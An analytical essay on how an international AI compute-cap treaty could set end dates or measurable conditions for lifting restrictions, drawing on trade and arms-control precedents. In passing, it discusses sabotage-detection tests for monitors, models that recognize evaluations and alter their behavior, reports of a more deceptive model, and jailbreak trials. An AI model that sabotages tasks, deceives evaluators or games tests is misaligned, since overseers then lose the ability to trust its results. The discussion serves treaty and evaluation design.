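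The MIRI draft treaty, by contrast, sets no end date. Scher and colleagues point out that this is common, and that the Chemical Weapons Convention has no end date either. Their main reason is that nobody knows how long it will take to learn to align superintelligence, or make it reliably pursue the goals people intend. A five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough. Even if alignment proved easy, they expect governments to need years to deal with unemployment, misuse and the concentration of power. They also worry that if one country left the agreement to race, others might follow.

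If the danger is as great as Scher and colleagues believe, ending the halt too early could be fatal, while ending it too late would only postpone benefits. But their draft gives restricted states very little control over when it ends. Amendments require consensus in the Executive Council, so the United States and China, its first members, each have a reverse veto. Other parties may suggest amendments and attend a review conference every three years, but the council need not adopt their suggestions. Scher and colleagues consider the consensus rule a strength because it resists short-term pressure to relax the thresholds.

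Withdrawing is not much of an alternative either, because a restricted state would lose its AI infrastructure without gaining the right to compete. A state may withdraw with 12 months' notice if extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk, but it must first give up or disable its large clusters of AI chips and its advanced chip-making equipment. If it then tried to build superintelligence, the other parties could act against it, with military force as a last resort.

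In the stalling condition, such a rule puts q close to 1, because a leader on the council only has to withhold its consent. A private gain of 100 is then worth nearly 100 to the leader, against a cost of 20. This breaks no promise, because the draft never promises a date. But to get restricted states to sign on these terms, leaders would have to offer them something other than a sunset, and probably much more of it at the start.

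### The nuclear treaty's 25-year term

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, resembles a two-tier AI regime. The treaty bars most parties from acquiring nuclear weapons, while a few states keep theirs and promise to negotiate on disarmament. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted it to last indefinitely. According to Nielsen and Simpson (2004), in *The NPT Withdrawal Clause and its Negotiating History*, Italy and West Germany resisted because they worried that NATO might dissolve and did not want to renounce nuclear weapons forever while the states that had them made no promise to disarm.

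As a compromise, the treaty provided for a conference after 25 years at which a majority of the parties would decide whether to continue it indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. Switzerland had wanted a fixed term, with a conference to review the treaty at the end, so that the nuclear powers could show in the meantime that they were limiting their own weapons. States under AI restrictions might give a similar reason for wanting a fixed term.

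Italy had proposed a different default, under which the treaty would run for a set number of years and then renew automatically for every government that had not given six months' notice. Graham explains in *The Duration of the Nuclear NonProliferation Treaty* that a common end date would put pressure on the parties to be ready to acquire nuclear weapons immediately afterwards, whereas the Italian clause would let individual states leave at the end of a term without ending the treaty for everyone. An AI agreement with this clause would stop a leader from keeping a restricted state in it against its will, though the agreement might unravel if one important state left and its rivals followed.

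The adopted text did not say what would happen if the conference failed to decide, though one more sentence would have settled this. In 1988, India (which had not joined the treaty) and Nigeria told the United Nations that the treaty would expire in 1995. Graham, who was General Counsel of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency but wrote in a personal capacity, argued the following year that it would continue until the parties agreed otherwise, and that the conference could not end it immediately. States without nuclear weapons that boycotted the conference would remain bound on Graham's reading but not on India's.

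Graham also argued that the conference could not attach new conditions to an extension, because that would take an amendment approved by every nuclear-weapon state in the treaty. If he was right, states without nuclear weapons could use their votes to bargain for promises, but could not write those promises into the treaty without the consent of the states that would have to keep them.

In May 1995, the conference extended the treaty indefinitely without a formal vote, and adopted a set of disarmament principles and a stronger review process. Many states without nuclear weapons had good reasons to agree, because the treaty also restrained their neighbors. But by making it permanent, they gave up the date on which the nuclear powers needed their votes. The extension broke no promise, because the NPT contained no promise that the restriction would end. However, restricted states in an AI agreement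 could face a similar offer when their first term ran out, and accepting it would leave them less able to enforce whatever they received in return.

### When the side that benefits decides on renewal

Governments impose anti-dumping duties, which are extra tariffs, on imports sold at unfairly low prices, usually below the price in the exporter's home market. Under World Trade Organization (WTO) rules in force since 1995, a duty must end after five years unless the importing state's own authorities find that dumping and the harm to local producers would probably continue or return without it. *United States Antidumping Measures on Oil Country Tubular Goods* describes ending the duty as the rule and continuing it as the exception. The same arrangement in an AI agreement would end the limits by default but let the leaders decide whether to renew them.

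In the European Union, renewal has become the normal result rather than the exception. Annual figures in the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) show that 74 of the 76 expiry reviews concluded from 2020 to 2024 (97 percent) renewed anti-dumping duties or similar duties against subsidies. This rate leaves out duties that lapsed because nobody asked for a review.

Renewal is less common in the United States, where two agencies have to agree to it. According to *Sunset Reviews*, by the US International Trade Commission (USITC), the authorities must revoke an order after five years unless the Department of Commerce finds that dumping or subsidies would probably continue or return, and USITC finds the same about the harm to American producers. Of 705 orders reviewed in the fiscal years 1998 to 2008, 53.2 percent stayed in force, 23.3 percent ended because of Commerce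 and 23.5 percent ended because of USITC, by the commission's own count.

With a five-year term and a renewal rate of 53.2 percent, the formula gives an average duration of about 11 years. If Commerce alone had decided, and had made the same decisions, 76.7 percent of orders would have continued and the average would have been over 21 years. Adding a second agency from the same government halved the expected duration. The formula assumes a constant chance of renewal, but that chance may rise as a measure gets older. In USITC's *Five-Year (“Sunset”) Review Status* (2009), Commerce revoked about 25 percent of the orders in the first round of reviews of its oldest duties and 17 percent of those in the second, perhaps because the duties that survive a first review have the most determined defenders.

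The five-year rule did make a difference. In *Antidumping Sunset Reviews*, Cadot, de Melo and Tumurchudur estimate that, among countries that used these duties between 1979 and 2005, the propensity to revoke a duty at five years rose from between 0 and 2 percent before the WTO rule to 45 percent after it. Duties covered by the rule also ended sooner on average. A lapse by default can therefore shorten restrictions even when the side that benefits from them conducts the review, although many still last well beyond five years.

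One reason is the test that the reviewers apply. *United States Sunset Reviews of Antidumping Measures on Oil Country Tubular Goods* quotes the Commerce Department's guidelines, under which it would normally find that dumping was likely to continue or return in any of three situations:

- dumping continued while the duty was in force;
- imports of the product stopped;
- dumping stopped, but imports fell significantly.

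An exporter would therefore have to stop dumping and still sell about as much as before, despite the duty. A badly written AI review could leave restricted states in the same position. If they had accidents while the cap was in force, the leaders could say AI was still dangerous, and if they had none, the leaders could say the cap was working.

Lobbying is another reason. Buzard (2017) models renewal decisions in *Temporary Trade Barriers*, assuming that the protected industry lobbies the government until another dollar of lobbying would add only a dollar to its expected profit. For example, if a duty is worth $100 million to an industry and another $1 million of lobbying would raise the chance of renewal by two percentage points, the industry expects to gain $2 million and spends the money. Buzard finds that renewal becomes more likely as the duty adds more to the industry's profits. In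 the stalling condition, a larger private gain, G, likewise gives incumbents a reason to spend more on raising q, so a rule that looked strong at signing may weaken as the AI market grows.

Buzard also finds that the foreign country's tariffs have no effect on renewal. Since WTO rules permit the importing state to extend its duties, the exporter's government has no reason to retaliate in the model. A lawful way to extend AI restrictions could likewise reduce R, the cooperation that a leader loses by stalling, because a leader that asks for an extension under the rules has not broken its promise. If R fell from 20 to 5 in the running example, it would be worth trying to stall with a 0.1 chance of success. Restricted states could accept this as long as q stayed low. A restricted state loses 50 by waiting, whether or not the limits end on time, and gains 80 if they do. Even if the leader always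 tried to stall, the state would have a 0.9 chance of gaining 80, so it would expect to gain 72 and lose 50, for a net gain of 22.

A five-year anti-dumping duty can last longer than five years, because WTO rules let it stay in force while a review is under way. *How Long are Five Years?* examined the 21 jurisdictions that have imposed more than 50 anti-dumping duties each and found that most start the new term only when the review is finished. According to the Hong Kong Trade and Industry Department's *European Union* (2026), the EU renewed its duty on Chinese tungsten carbide for five years in June 2017 and again in August 2023, so the five-year term lasted more than six. The duty, which came from a case the EU opened in December 1988, was still in force in March 2026. An AI agreement could prevent such overruns by letting the cap lapse on the original date, whether or not the review was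 finished.

### A term that nobody could extend

For decades before 1995, rich countries limited imports of textiles and clothing under supposedly temporary arrangements that they kept extending. The Agreement on Textiles and Clothing, which took effect with the WTO in 1995, gave them ten years to return to normal trade rules and barred any extension. They had to bring 16 percent of their trade in these products under normal rules in 1995, another 17 percent in 1998, 18 percent in 2002 and the remaining 49 percent at the beginning of 2005.

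The importing states could choose which products to free first, and mostly chose ones on which they had no quotas. Most of the restrictions that mattered therefore remained until the last day, when a promise kept in stages is least reliable. The quotas still ended on time. An importing state that wanted to keep them had no renewal procedure to use, so it would have had to break WTO rules openly and risk retaliation by the exporters. In terms of the stalling condition, the ban on extension lowered q, and the wider trading system kept R and F high. An AI agreement could copy the ban, but this would only lower q unless the agreement also belonged to a larger system that the leaders valued.

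Part of the restriction soon came back. Chinese clothing exports surged in 2005, and before the end of that year both the European Union and the United States had negotiated new limits with China. They could do this because China had accepted a special safeguard on textiles when it joined the WTO. The new limits were also temporary and were gone by 2009, so the quotas on China ended several years late.

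An expired compute cap could return in another form, such as a licensing rule or a safety standard that only the incumbents' models meet. The agreement could forbid measures with the same effect as the cap, though the parties would then argue about which measures those were. The American chip controls would be the hardest case, because the United States could keep them after the cap lapsed. A sunset that did not cover them might leave Chinese developers free to train larger models but without the chips to do it.

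## Measurable conditions for lifting restrictions

A relaxation condition raises the cap when some test shows that AI development has become safe enough, whereas an expiry date ends the restriction whether or not the danger has passed. A leader that sincerely worries about safety should prefer the condition. A restricted state has to check the wording more carefully, because the leader can dispute every vague term, which raises q, the chance that stalling succeeds.

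A condition for lifting restrictions has to track the real risk, and parties that distrust each other have to be able to check it. These requirements conflict. Inspectors can count chips, but the number of chips is a poor measure of danger. They could not confirm that "researchers know how to control superintelligence," even though that condition tracks the danger well.

People will also try to manipulate the result of the condition. Finke expects companies with money at stake to try to meet a condition's wording regardless of its purpose, while others may spend money to keep the limits after AI has become safe enough to develop. Leaders who are exempt under a two-tier regime belong to the second group, and leaders under an equal cap could belong to either.

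### Finke's seven types

Negotiators would have no existing clause to copy. Finke surveyed nine arms-control and environmental treaties, from the Washington Naval Treaty to the Paris Agreement, and found that none contains criteria for ending the whole treaty. They mostly regulate how a state may leave when the treaty has not achieved its purpose.

Finke sorts the possible rules for an AI agreement into seven types and rates each on accuracy, verifiability (whether everyone can tell that the condition holds), preservation of sovereignty (how free a state remains to change course) and precedent. The ratings are Finke's qualitative judgments.

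| Type of condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| No condition | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A single global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
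| Conditions specified later | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

The score for verifying an absence of incidents looks too high. Finke concedes that it can be unclear whether an AI system or its user caused the harm. One database counted 370 incidents in 2025 and attributed 211 of them to malicious actors, so a saboteur wanting to keep the cap could add another without attracting much notice. A period without incidents under the cap is also weak evidence about the safety of the more powerful systems that would be allowed once it is lifted.

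If the cap can rise only once a global AI project is in place, any state that has to join the project can keep the cap in force by staying out.

Only progress in preparedness scores high on accuracy. Preparedness covers safety research and society's ability to cope with effects such as cyberattacks and job losses. A council of experts could judge it by estimating the chance of human extinction over, say, the next 25 years with and without the agreement. But governments may weigh the risks differently from the council, or be more or less cautious, and would hesitate to hand the decision to it.

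The council could instead check off a list of technical problems, similar to the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics. Finke mentions AI systems with mathematical proofs of safety, systems whose outputs researchers can fully explain from their internal workings, and systems that resist attempts to extract harmful answers. The last is closest to current practice. Finke describes a trial in which paid testers spent 3,000 hours attacking a system, and none got harmful answers on all ten test questions. When the developer opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. Whether the system met a condition for lifting restrictions would therefore have depended on which trial the condition was based on.

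### What others would require

Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions for lifting the halt in the MIRI draft treaty:

- a strong field of alignment research with a record, over years, of solving the problems it takes on;
- an established consensus that methods for aligning superintelligence work;
- strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous systems;
- a cautious AI development project under global monitoring.

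They leave the details open, and add that world leaders may also want to see progress on unemployment, the concentration of power and geopolitical instability. Each condition addresses a real concern, but together they could delay the sunset for a very long time. If each of the four conditions had an independent 70 percent chance of being met within ten years, the chance of all four being met in that time would be only 24 percent. In practice the chances would be linked, which would raise that figure somewhat, but a leader that wanted delay would still need only one condition to remain in doubt.

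The October 2025 superintelligence statement, which tens of thousands of people signed, has a shorter list of conditions. As Scher and colleagues quote it, the statement calls for prohibiting development until scientists broadly agree that it will be safe and controllable, and until it has "strong public buy-in". A treaty would have to turn both conditions into numbers. If 80 percent of scientists had to agree, the parties would still need to settle who counts as a scientist and how many of them may work for incumbents. They would also need to decide which public's support counts. Voters in a leading state may oppose lifting the cap because they fear foreign competition, which has no bearing on whether the technology is safe.

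A more technical approach is to ask developers for a safety case. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Builders of other safety-critical systems have long written them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) uses "safe enough" to mean that a system does not pose unacceptable risk. A company can decide for itself which risks are unacceptable, but states that sign a treaty would have to agree on them.

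In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) continues. Ideally the documents would amount to safety cases, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star" because AI is hard to assess as rigorously as aviation or nuclear power. According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, the documents should cover how developers train a model to behave, how they contain it and how they monitor it. Someone from another team looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissenting report. Senior leaders then review the case, and each can veto the run.

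These rules are sensible for a company that might otherwise move too fast, but a treaty that copied them would invite stalling, because any reviewer could block the sunset by writing a dissenting report. The rules also set out only what a developer needs before it may continue, whereas a sunset requires a sufficient condition, one that obliges the parties to lift the limit once it is met. Finke urges AI companies to develop their existing release requirements into conditions of this kind.

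OpenAI's pause shows how much the decision to lift a restriction depends on whether the decision-maker wants it lifted. Singh reports in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* that the company stopped training its most capable models in September and resumed on 1 October after adding safeguards. Three weeks later, the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research said they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system. OpenAI had an incentive to judge its safeguards good enough to resume, but a leading developer deciding whether to release a rival from a cap could have cited the same vulnerabilities as grounds for waiting.

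### A clause for raising the cap

Parties that want to raise a cap from 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP once it is "safe enough" first have to decide what to measure. OpenAI's proposal of 30 November would make developers show adequate safeguards at successive levels of capability. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the first level would focus on whether developers can reliably monitor a model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) calls this property monitorability. A model has more of it if someone who follows its reasoning and its actions can count on catching its errors and any dangerous conduct. Monitoring is easier, for instance, when the model writes out its intention to cheat.

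OpenAI favors using perplexity, along with other tests, to set the levels. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A perplexity of 8 means the model predicts as well as if it were choosing evenly among eight possible next words. But InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, accepts that the figures are hard to compare between laboratories and don't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify the figures OpenAI has published, which come from its internal code. For now, these problems would make it hard for a treaty between rivals to rely on perplexity.

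A direct test of monitoring is easier to write down. An evaluator could instruct a model to secretly sabotage an ordinary task, for example by hiding a flaw in a program, and record whether an automatic monitor flags it. A first draft of the clause might contain these terms, with invented numbers.

| Element | First draft |
|---|---|
| Metric | The share of sabotage attempts that the monitor misses |
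| Test set | 300 attempts during long software tasks, drawn from a secret pool |
| Pass mark | No missed attempts, and false alarms on at most 1 percent of honest runs |
| Evaluator | A testing body named in the treaty |
| Deadline | A report within 90 days of a complete application |
| Missing evidence | The condition counts as unmet |

If the report records a pass, the cap rises 30 days later without a vote. A leader could use any line of the draft to stall, even though the draft looks precise.

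The leader could argue that the metric is too narrow, because a monitor that catches sabotage may do nothing about people who misuse the model, and it might be right. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described how limited internal use of a new model revealed failures that existing tests had not captured, and OpenAI paused access while it built new ones. The treaty therefore can't ban new tests. It could provide that a new test applies only to the next rise in the cap unless a majority of restricted states agrees to use it sooner, so a leader with real evidence would have to persuade them.

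The leader could also argue that a pass by today's model proves nothing about later models, which are sometimes worse. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by thezvi, quotes a report that OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive in tests than its predecessor. The treaty can address this objection by requiring every model trained under the higher cap to pass the same test before anyone uses it. A failure would then stop that model but leave the new cap in place. The treaty should also let any party submit a model, because otherwise the leader could prevent a pass by never submitting one.

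thezvi reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to found a safety standards body by early 2027. If the treaty adopted that body's tests, incumbents would have written the tests that decide when restrictions on their competitors are lifted. A leader could also claim that the tasks had leaked, which would be a good reason to replace them, and then take a year to prepare new ones. To limit such delays, the parties could store several sealed pools of tasks at signing and require the evaluator to open the next one within 30 days of a leak.

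The clause has to fix both the number of attempts in the test and the number of retests, because either side can use them to change the result. A monitor that misses one attempt in 100 has a 5 percent chance of catching all 300 attempts (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05), while a much better monitor, which misses one in 1,000, has a 74 percent chance. If the leader asks for 3,000 attempts in the name of rigor and still allows no misses, the better monitor's chance falls to 5 percent. Those who want the cap lifted can also cheat by repeating the test, since the worse monitor has about a 40 percent chance of passing at least once in ten tries. Allowing a single retest of 300 attempts would raise the better monitor's chance to 93 percent and the worse one's to 10 percent.

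A leader might block any evaluator's appointment, withhold its budget or refuse its staff entry. Naming a reserve evaluator and collecting the money in advance would prevent the first two. Because the 90-day deadline starts only once a submission is "complete", a leader could delay it by repeatedly asking for another document. The 90 days should instead start when the evaluator receives the model, and the treaty should allow only one request for further information.

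The rule on missing evidence needs the most care because leading developers hold much of the evidence. OpenAI's arrangement with Apollo Research, one of four outside groups it admitted in November 2026, shows what evidence can be missing. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, quotes the terms. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo may publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

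That is reasonable for a published assessment. But under the draft clause, a leader could keep the cap by declining to confirm something. A better rule would count missing evidence against the party that controls it. If a restricted state hid its model's records, the condition would remain unmet, but if a leader withheld records, the evaluator would treat that point as satisfied. This risks raising the cap when nobody has seen the records. A more cautious version would raise it only part of the way, perhaps to 3 × 10^24 FLOP, until the leader produced them.

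Closing most of these gaps is not enough. In the running example, the leader stalls unless q is below 0.2. If each of the six elements gave the leader an independent 10 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds would be 47 percent. To bring q below 0.2, the drafters would have to cut the chance at each element to about 3.6 percent. Each additional test makes the condition more accurate but gives the leader six more terms to dispute.

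### How long a test lasts

The test that a clause relies on may stop working before the parties need it. The research group Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, in July 2025, when the best AI score was about 5 percent. QbitAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 percent on a corrected version and that Epoch had declared the test saturated, meaning it could no longer distinguish between the best models. That was about 14 months after the launch, less than a third of a five-year treaty term.

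SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of 500 programming problems, failed for other reasons. OpenAI found flawed tests and signs that material from the benchmark had leaked into training data, and recommended a replacement. Its audit, reported by The Decoder, covered 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4 percent of these, or about 82 problems, had tests that rejected correct solutions. That is 16 percent of the whole set. If a treaty had required a score of 90 percent to lift restrictions, faulty tests could have kept restricted states waiting.

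METR's test measures the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart at 16 hours or more, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. If a condition for lifting restrictions had referred to a 40-hour model, no one could have reliably identified one.

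These tests measure ability, but a safety condition needs them too. The technical conditions Finke sketches generally require a safety result from a system above a stated level of capability, since a weak system is easy to make safe. Finke also considers limiting systems directly by what they can do, for example banning those that can copy themselves without human help. Such a limit might need no relaxation condition, because it would apply only to dangerous systems, but it would depend even more heavily on tests of ability.

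A cap could keep tests useful for longer by slowing progress, but the effect would be limited unless the agreement also restricted research on algorithms, as the MIRI draft does. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the compute needed for a given ability has fallen by a factor of three each year. If that continued for five years, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP would then match one that takes about 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP today. In a two-tier regime, where the leaders keep building, tests would stop being useful about as fast as they do now.

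Models may also recognize that they are being tested. In its September guidelines, OpenAI asks developers to track whether a model does this and changes its behavior, 卜 reports. In the worked example, a model that recognized the test might make its sabotage easy to spot, making the monitor look better than it was. Evaluators can hide tests among ordinary work and compare the results with records of real use. thezvi notes that one of the claims Apollo will assess is that OpenAI's models have not attempted subversion during internal use. But no evaluator can completely rule out test recognition, so a leader could cite it to dispute any good result. The treaty would have to specify beforehand which checks are enough.

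### Fixing the conditions now or later

Tests soon become outdated, which is a good argument for specifying the conditions later. Finke adds that living under the cap would show the parties how it affected safety research. The ozone treaties are a partial precedent. The Vienna Convention of 1985 committed states to research but not to binding emissions cuts, which the Montreal Protocol added two years later. Finke would instead impose the AI restrictions from the start and write the conditions for relaxing them later.

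Because of this reversal, delays in talks on the conditions for relaxing restrictions would hold back the restricted states, whereas delays in the ozone talks let manufacturers carry on as before. The restricted states would also be bargaining after giving up much of their leverage. Finke's five-year deadline protects them only if the cap lapses when talks fail.

*Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examined the safety policies of 12 AI developers and concluded that discretionary wording limits what regulators can verify, while details left for later limit what anyone can assess before a risk materializes. A restricted state would have the same difficulty judging a promise to lift restrictions if the conditions had not yet been set. In the running example, the state loses 50 by waiting and gains 80 if the limits end on time, so it needs to be at least 62.5 percent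 confident that they will. Few governments could be that confident if their rivals would help write the test years later.

If the treaty fixes everything at signing, the cap might rise because a model passed a worthless test. A workable compromise is to put a complete but provisional condition into the treaty and let the parties replace it only if a majority of the restricted states agrees. If talks on a better test failed, the provisional one would still apply, so the leaders could not gain time by prolonging the talks. Restricted states might demand large concessions for repairing a test that had become too easy, or refuse to repair it at all. The parties could limit the damage by letting each pass raise the cap by only one step and requiring a new test before the next.

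## Giving the decision to an independent body

Even a carefully worded test needs someone to decide whether a model has passed it. If the leader decides, it will be tempted to stall when its promise falls due. Economists have studied this kind of temptation in governments since the 1970s, and one of their main remedies is to give the decision to someone without that temptation.

### Why a government might give up a decision

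Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed that time inconsistency can be a problem even for a government that wants exactly what its citizens want. They call a policy consistent if, in every period, it is the best choice given what people have already done. Patents show how such a policy can do harm. A government promises inventors a temporary monopoly so that they will pay for research, but once an invention exists, society would do better to let everyone copy it. Inventors who expected the government to cancel their patents would not do the research. A restricted state is in a similar position to the inventors, because it bears its costs first and its reward depends on someone else's later decision.

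Their main example is inflation, where they assume that

u = u* + λ(xᵉ − x)

Here u is unemployment, u* is its normal level, x is inflation, xᵉ is the inflation people expect, and λ measures how strongly unexpected inflation affects unemployment. Suppose, with invented numbers, that λ is 0.5, normal unemployment is 5 percent, and the government wants to minimize the loss function x²/2 + 8u. If people expect no inflation, the government can create 4 percent inflation and bring unemployment down to 3 percent, which cuts its loss from 40 to 32. But people can work this out, so they expect 4 percent. Unemployment then stays at 5 percent and the loss is 48, compared with 40 if the government had been unable to create inflation.

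In *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, Rogoff (1985) proposed appointing a central banker who cares more about inflation than society does. In the example, a banker who gave unemployment a quarter of the weight the government gives it would choose 1 percent inflation. Unemployment would still be 5 percent, and the loss by the government's own measure would fall from 48 to 40.5. But such a banker does too little for employment when a large shock hits the economy, so Rogoff concluded that the ideal banker gives inflation a large but finite weight.

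A judge of the sunset would similarly need to have no stake in the leader's private gain, G. Suppose an extension would impose a loss of 80 on the restricted states. A judge who ignored G and compared this loss with the safety benefit, S, would reject an extension with no safety benefit and approve one with a benefit of 100. A judge who counted the restricted states' loss one and a half times, as 120, would reject both. This second judge would make the promise easier to believe, but would let the cap rise despite a real danger when the safety benefit was 100.

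Rogoff writes in *Risks to Central-Bank Independence* (2021) that very few countries had meaningfully independent central banks in 1985. Independence has since become the norm, and inflation, which still exceeded 40 percent in 45 countries in 1992, has fallen almost everywhere. He attributes the fall more to independence than to cheap Chinese imports or computers, because of when each country brought its inflation down. The timing is suggestive, but countries tired of inflation may also have been the most willing to make their central banks independent.

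### Where the comparison with central banks fails

Referees of the 1985 paper objected that a government could strip away a central bank's independence whenever it liked. Rogoff answers that independence puts useful obstacles in the government's way. A government could overcome them, but it might have to change a law, for example, and explain itself to voters and investors while it did so. Rogoff (2025), in *Discussion of “Lessons for the FOMC’s Monetary Policy Strategy” by Carl Walsh*, says that political pressure on monetary policy has come back strongly in the past decade, though he still considers an independent central bank the most reliable solution.

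A leading state can defy an international body much more easily than a domestic one. It can stop paying the body, refuse its inspectors entry or ignore its ruling, and no higher authority will intervene. Giving the body the decision therefore replaces the state's promise to lift the limits with a promise to obey the ruling, which it may also want to break.

Even so, a judge that cannot enforce its rulings may raise R, the future cooperation a leader loses by stalling. Without a judge, many other governments will not know whether to believe the leader, which calls the systems unsafe, or the restricted states, which call them safe. If the leader keeps stalling after a ruling against it, they can see that it is breaking its word. In the running example, the leader would no longer gain from stalling if it lost 60 units of cooperation, rather than 20, by defying a ruling.

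The effect of a ruling also depends on who has to act on it. A central bank sets interest rates itself, but a body that rules on AI restrictions relies on states to act. When it rules that an equal cap has risen, restricted states can start larger training runs, and a leader that objects has to find a way to stop them. But if the restriction is an export control on chips, the leader can defeat the ruling by not issuing licenses. Delegation therefore suits caps better than export controls.

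Central banks are also easier to hold to account than a body that sets an AI cap would be, because anyone can compare inflation with a target, but nobody can observe how dangerous an AI system would have been if the cap had risen a year earlier.

### Advising, certifying and lifting

An advisory body recommends a decision that the parties can reject. It can make a bad excuse embarrassing, but it hardly changes q, the chance that stalling succeeds. A certifying body settles a question of fact, such as whether a monitor caught every act of sabotage in a test. The leader can no longer dispute the result, though it can still vote against lifting the limits or argue that other facts matter more. A self-executing finding lifts the restriction without a further decision, much as a report by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) triggered part of the sanctions relief in the 2015 Iran nuclear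 deal.

Only a self-executing finding removes the leader's vote at the end, so it is also the hardest kind for leaders to accept. Finke would have the same organization propose the conditions for relaxing restrictions and determine when they are met. The parties would approve the conditions, and because some governments fear AI more than others, this guards against conditions that are too lax or too strict. This division works for a restricted state only if the governments cannot vote again after the organization makes its finding.

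### Building the body

Suppose the body has nine members. The leaders appoint three, the restricted states appoint three, and the two groups choose the other three together. A leader could paralyze such a body by rejecting every joint candidate. By December 2019, the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body had too few members to hear new appeals because the United States had blocked appointments. An AI treaty could prevent this by having the parties agree on a long list of candidates at signing. Any seat that stayed empty for 60 days would be filled by lot from that list.

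The voting rule matters as much as the membership. We assume that the six appointed members always vote with the side that chose them, and that each joint member independently has a 0.3 chance of backing the leader regardless of the evidence.

| Rule | Joint members the leader needs | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Lifting takes 6 of 9 votes | 1 of 3 | 0.66 |
| A simple majority decides | 2 of 3 | 0.22 |
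| Keeping the limits takes 6 of 9 votes | 3 of 3 | 0.03 |

In the running example, the leader stalls unless q is below 0.2, so even a simple majority would not quite deter it. Requiring six votes to keep the limits would deter it, but a leader with real evidence of danger would then have to persuade all three joint members or win over a member appointed by the restricted states. The calculation also assumes that the members judge independently, but they could all make the same mistake if they all relied on one report from a leading laboratory.

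A body that depends on yearly contributions is vulnerable to pressure from the states that pay most, particularly in the year of the decision. The parties could instead pay for its whole term when they sign. The money would have to cover computers and technical staff, because a body that cannot run tests itself has to accept other people's results. The body would also need the right to interview employees, read incident records and choose which sites to visit, in restricted states as well as leading ones.

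The treaty also needs a rule for what happens if the body misses its deadline, because its members are likely to disagree. Finke expects that a survey of AI experts in the United States and China would currently produce many contradictory answers and no clear majority. If the limits continue after a missed deadline, a leader can preserve them just by keeping the body's members divided, and if the limits end, restricted states have the same incentive to divide them. Raising the cap slightly after each missed deadline would give neither side everything it wants from a deadlock.

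Finally, the parties need a way to overrule the body if it makes a terrible mistake. Some economists would let a government override its central bank but attach a penalty, so that the government would do it only in extreme circumstances. In an AI agreement, an override could require a majority of the restricted states as well as a majority of all the parties. The states leading in AI could not use it alone, but they could act with others if the body had missed an obvious danger.

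### The sanctions on Iraq

The United Nations sanctions on Iraq show what can happen when inspectors have strong powers to investigate but no power to decide. The Security Council banned almost all trade with Iraq in August 1990, four days after Iraq invaded Kuwait. After the war, *United Nations Security Council Resolution 687* (1991) set the terms for relief, which required Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons, its nuclear weapons program and all ballistic missiles with a range above 150 kilometers.

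The IAEA would inspect the nuclear program, and a new Special Commission, UNSCOM, would inspect the rest. They could search sites that Iraq had not declared. The timetable suggested the process would take only months. Iraq had 15 days to declare its weapons, the Secretary-General had 45 days to prepare an inspection plan, and Iraq was to hand over the chemical and biological weapons within 45 days after the Council approved that plan.

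The resolution set different tests for Iraq's exports and imports. Under paragraph 22, the ban on buying Iraqi goods, including oil, would have "no further force or effect" once the Council had approved a compensation program and agreed that Iraq had completed its disarmament. Under paragraph 21, the Council would review the ban on selling goods to Iraq every 60 days in light of the government's "policies and practices", a much broader test. Both bans continued by default, and any of the five permanent members could veto a decision to end them. *Resolution 689 (1991)* set the same default for the Council's observers on the Iraq-Kuwait border, whose mission could end only by a further Council decision.

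The United States soon made clear that disarmament would not be enough to end the sanctions. By 20 May 1991, the American and British governments had both said that sanctions would stay until Saddam Hussein lost power, according to MEES's *US and UK Affirm No Easing of UN Sanctions* (1991). Two days later, Secretary of State James Baker told Congress much the same. Fletcher and Theodoulou (1991), in *Baker Says Sanctions Must Stay as Long*, pointed out that this went beyond the terms of the ceasefire resolution, adopted seven weeks earlier.

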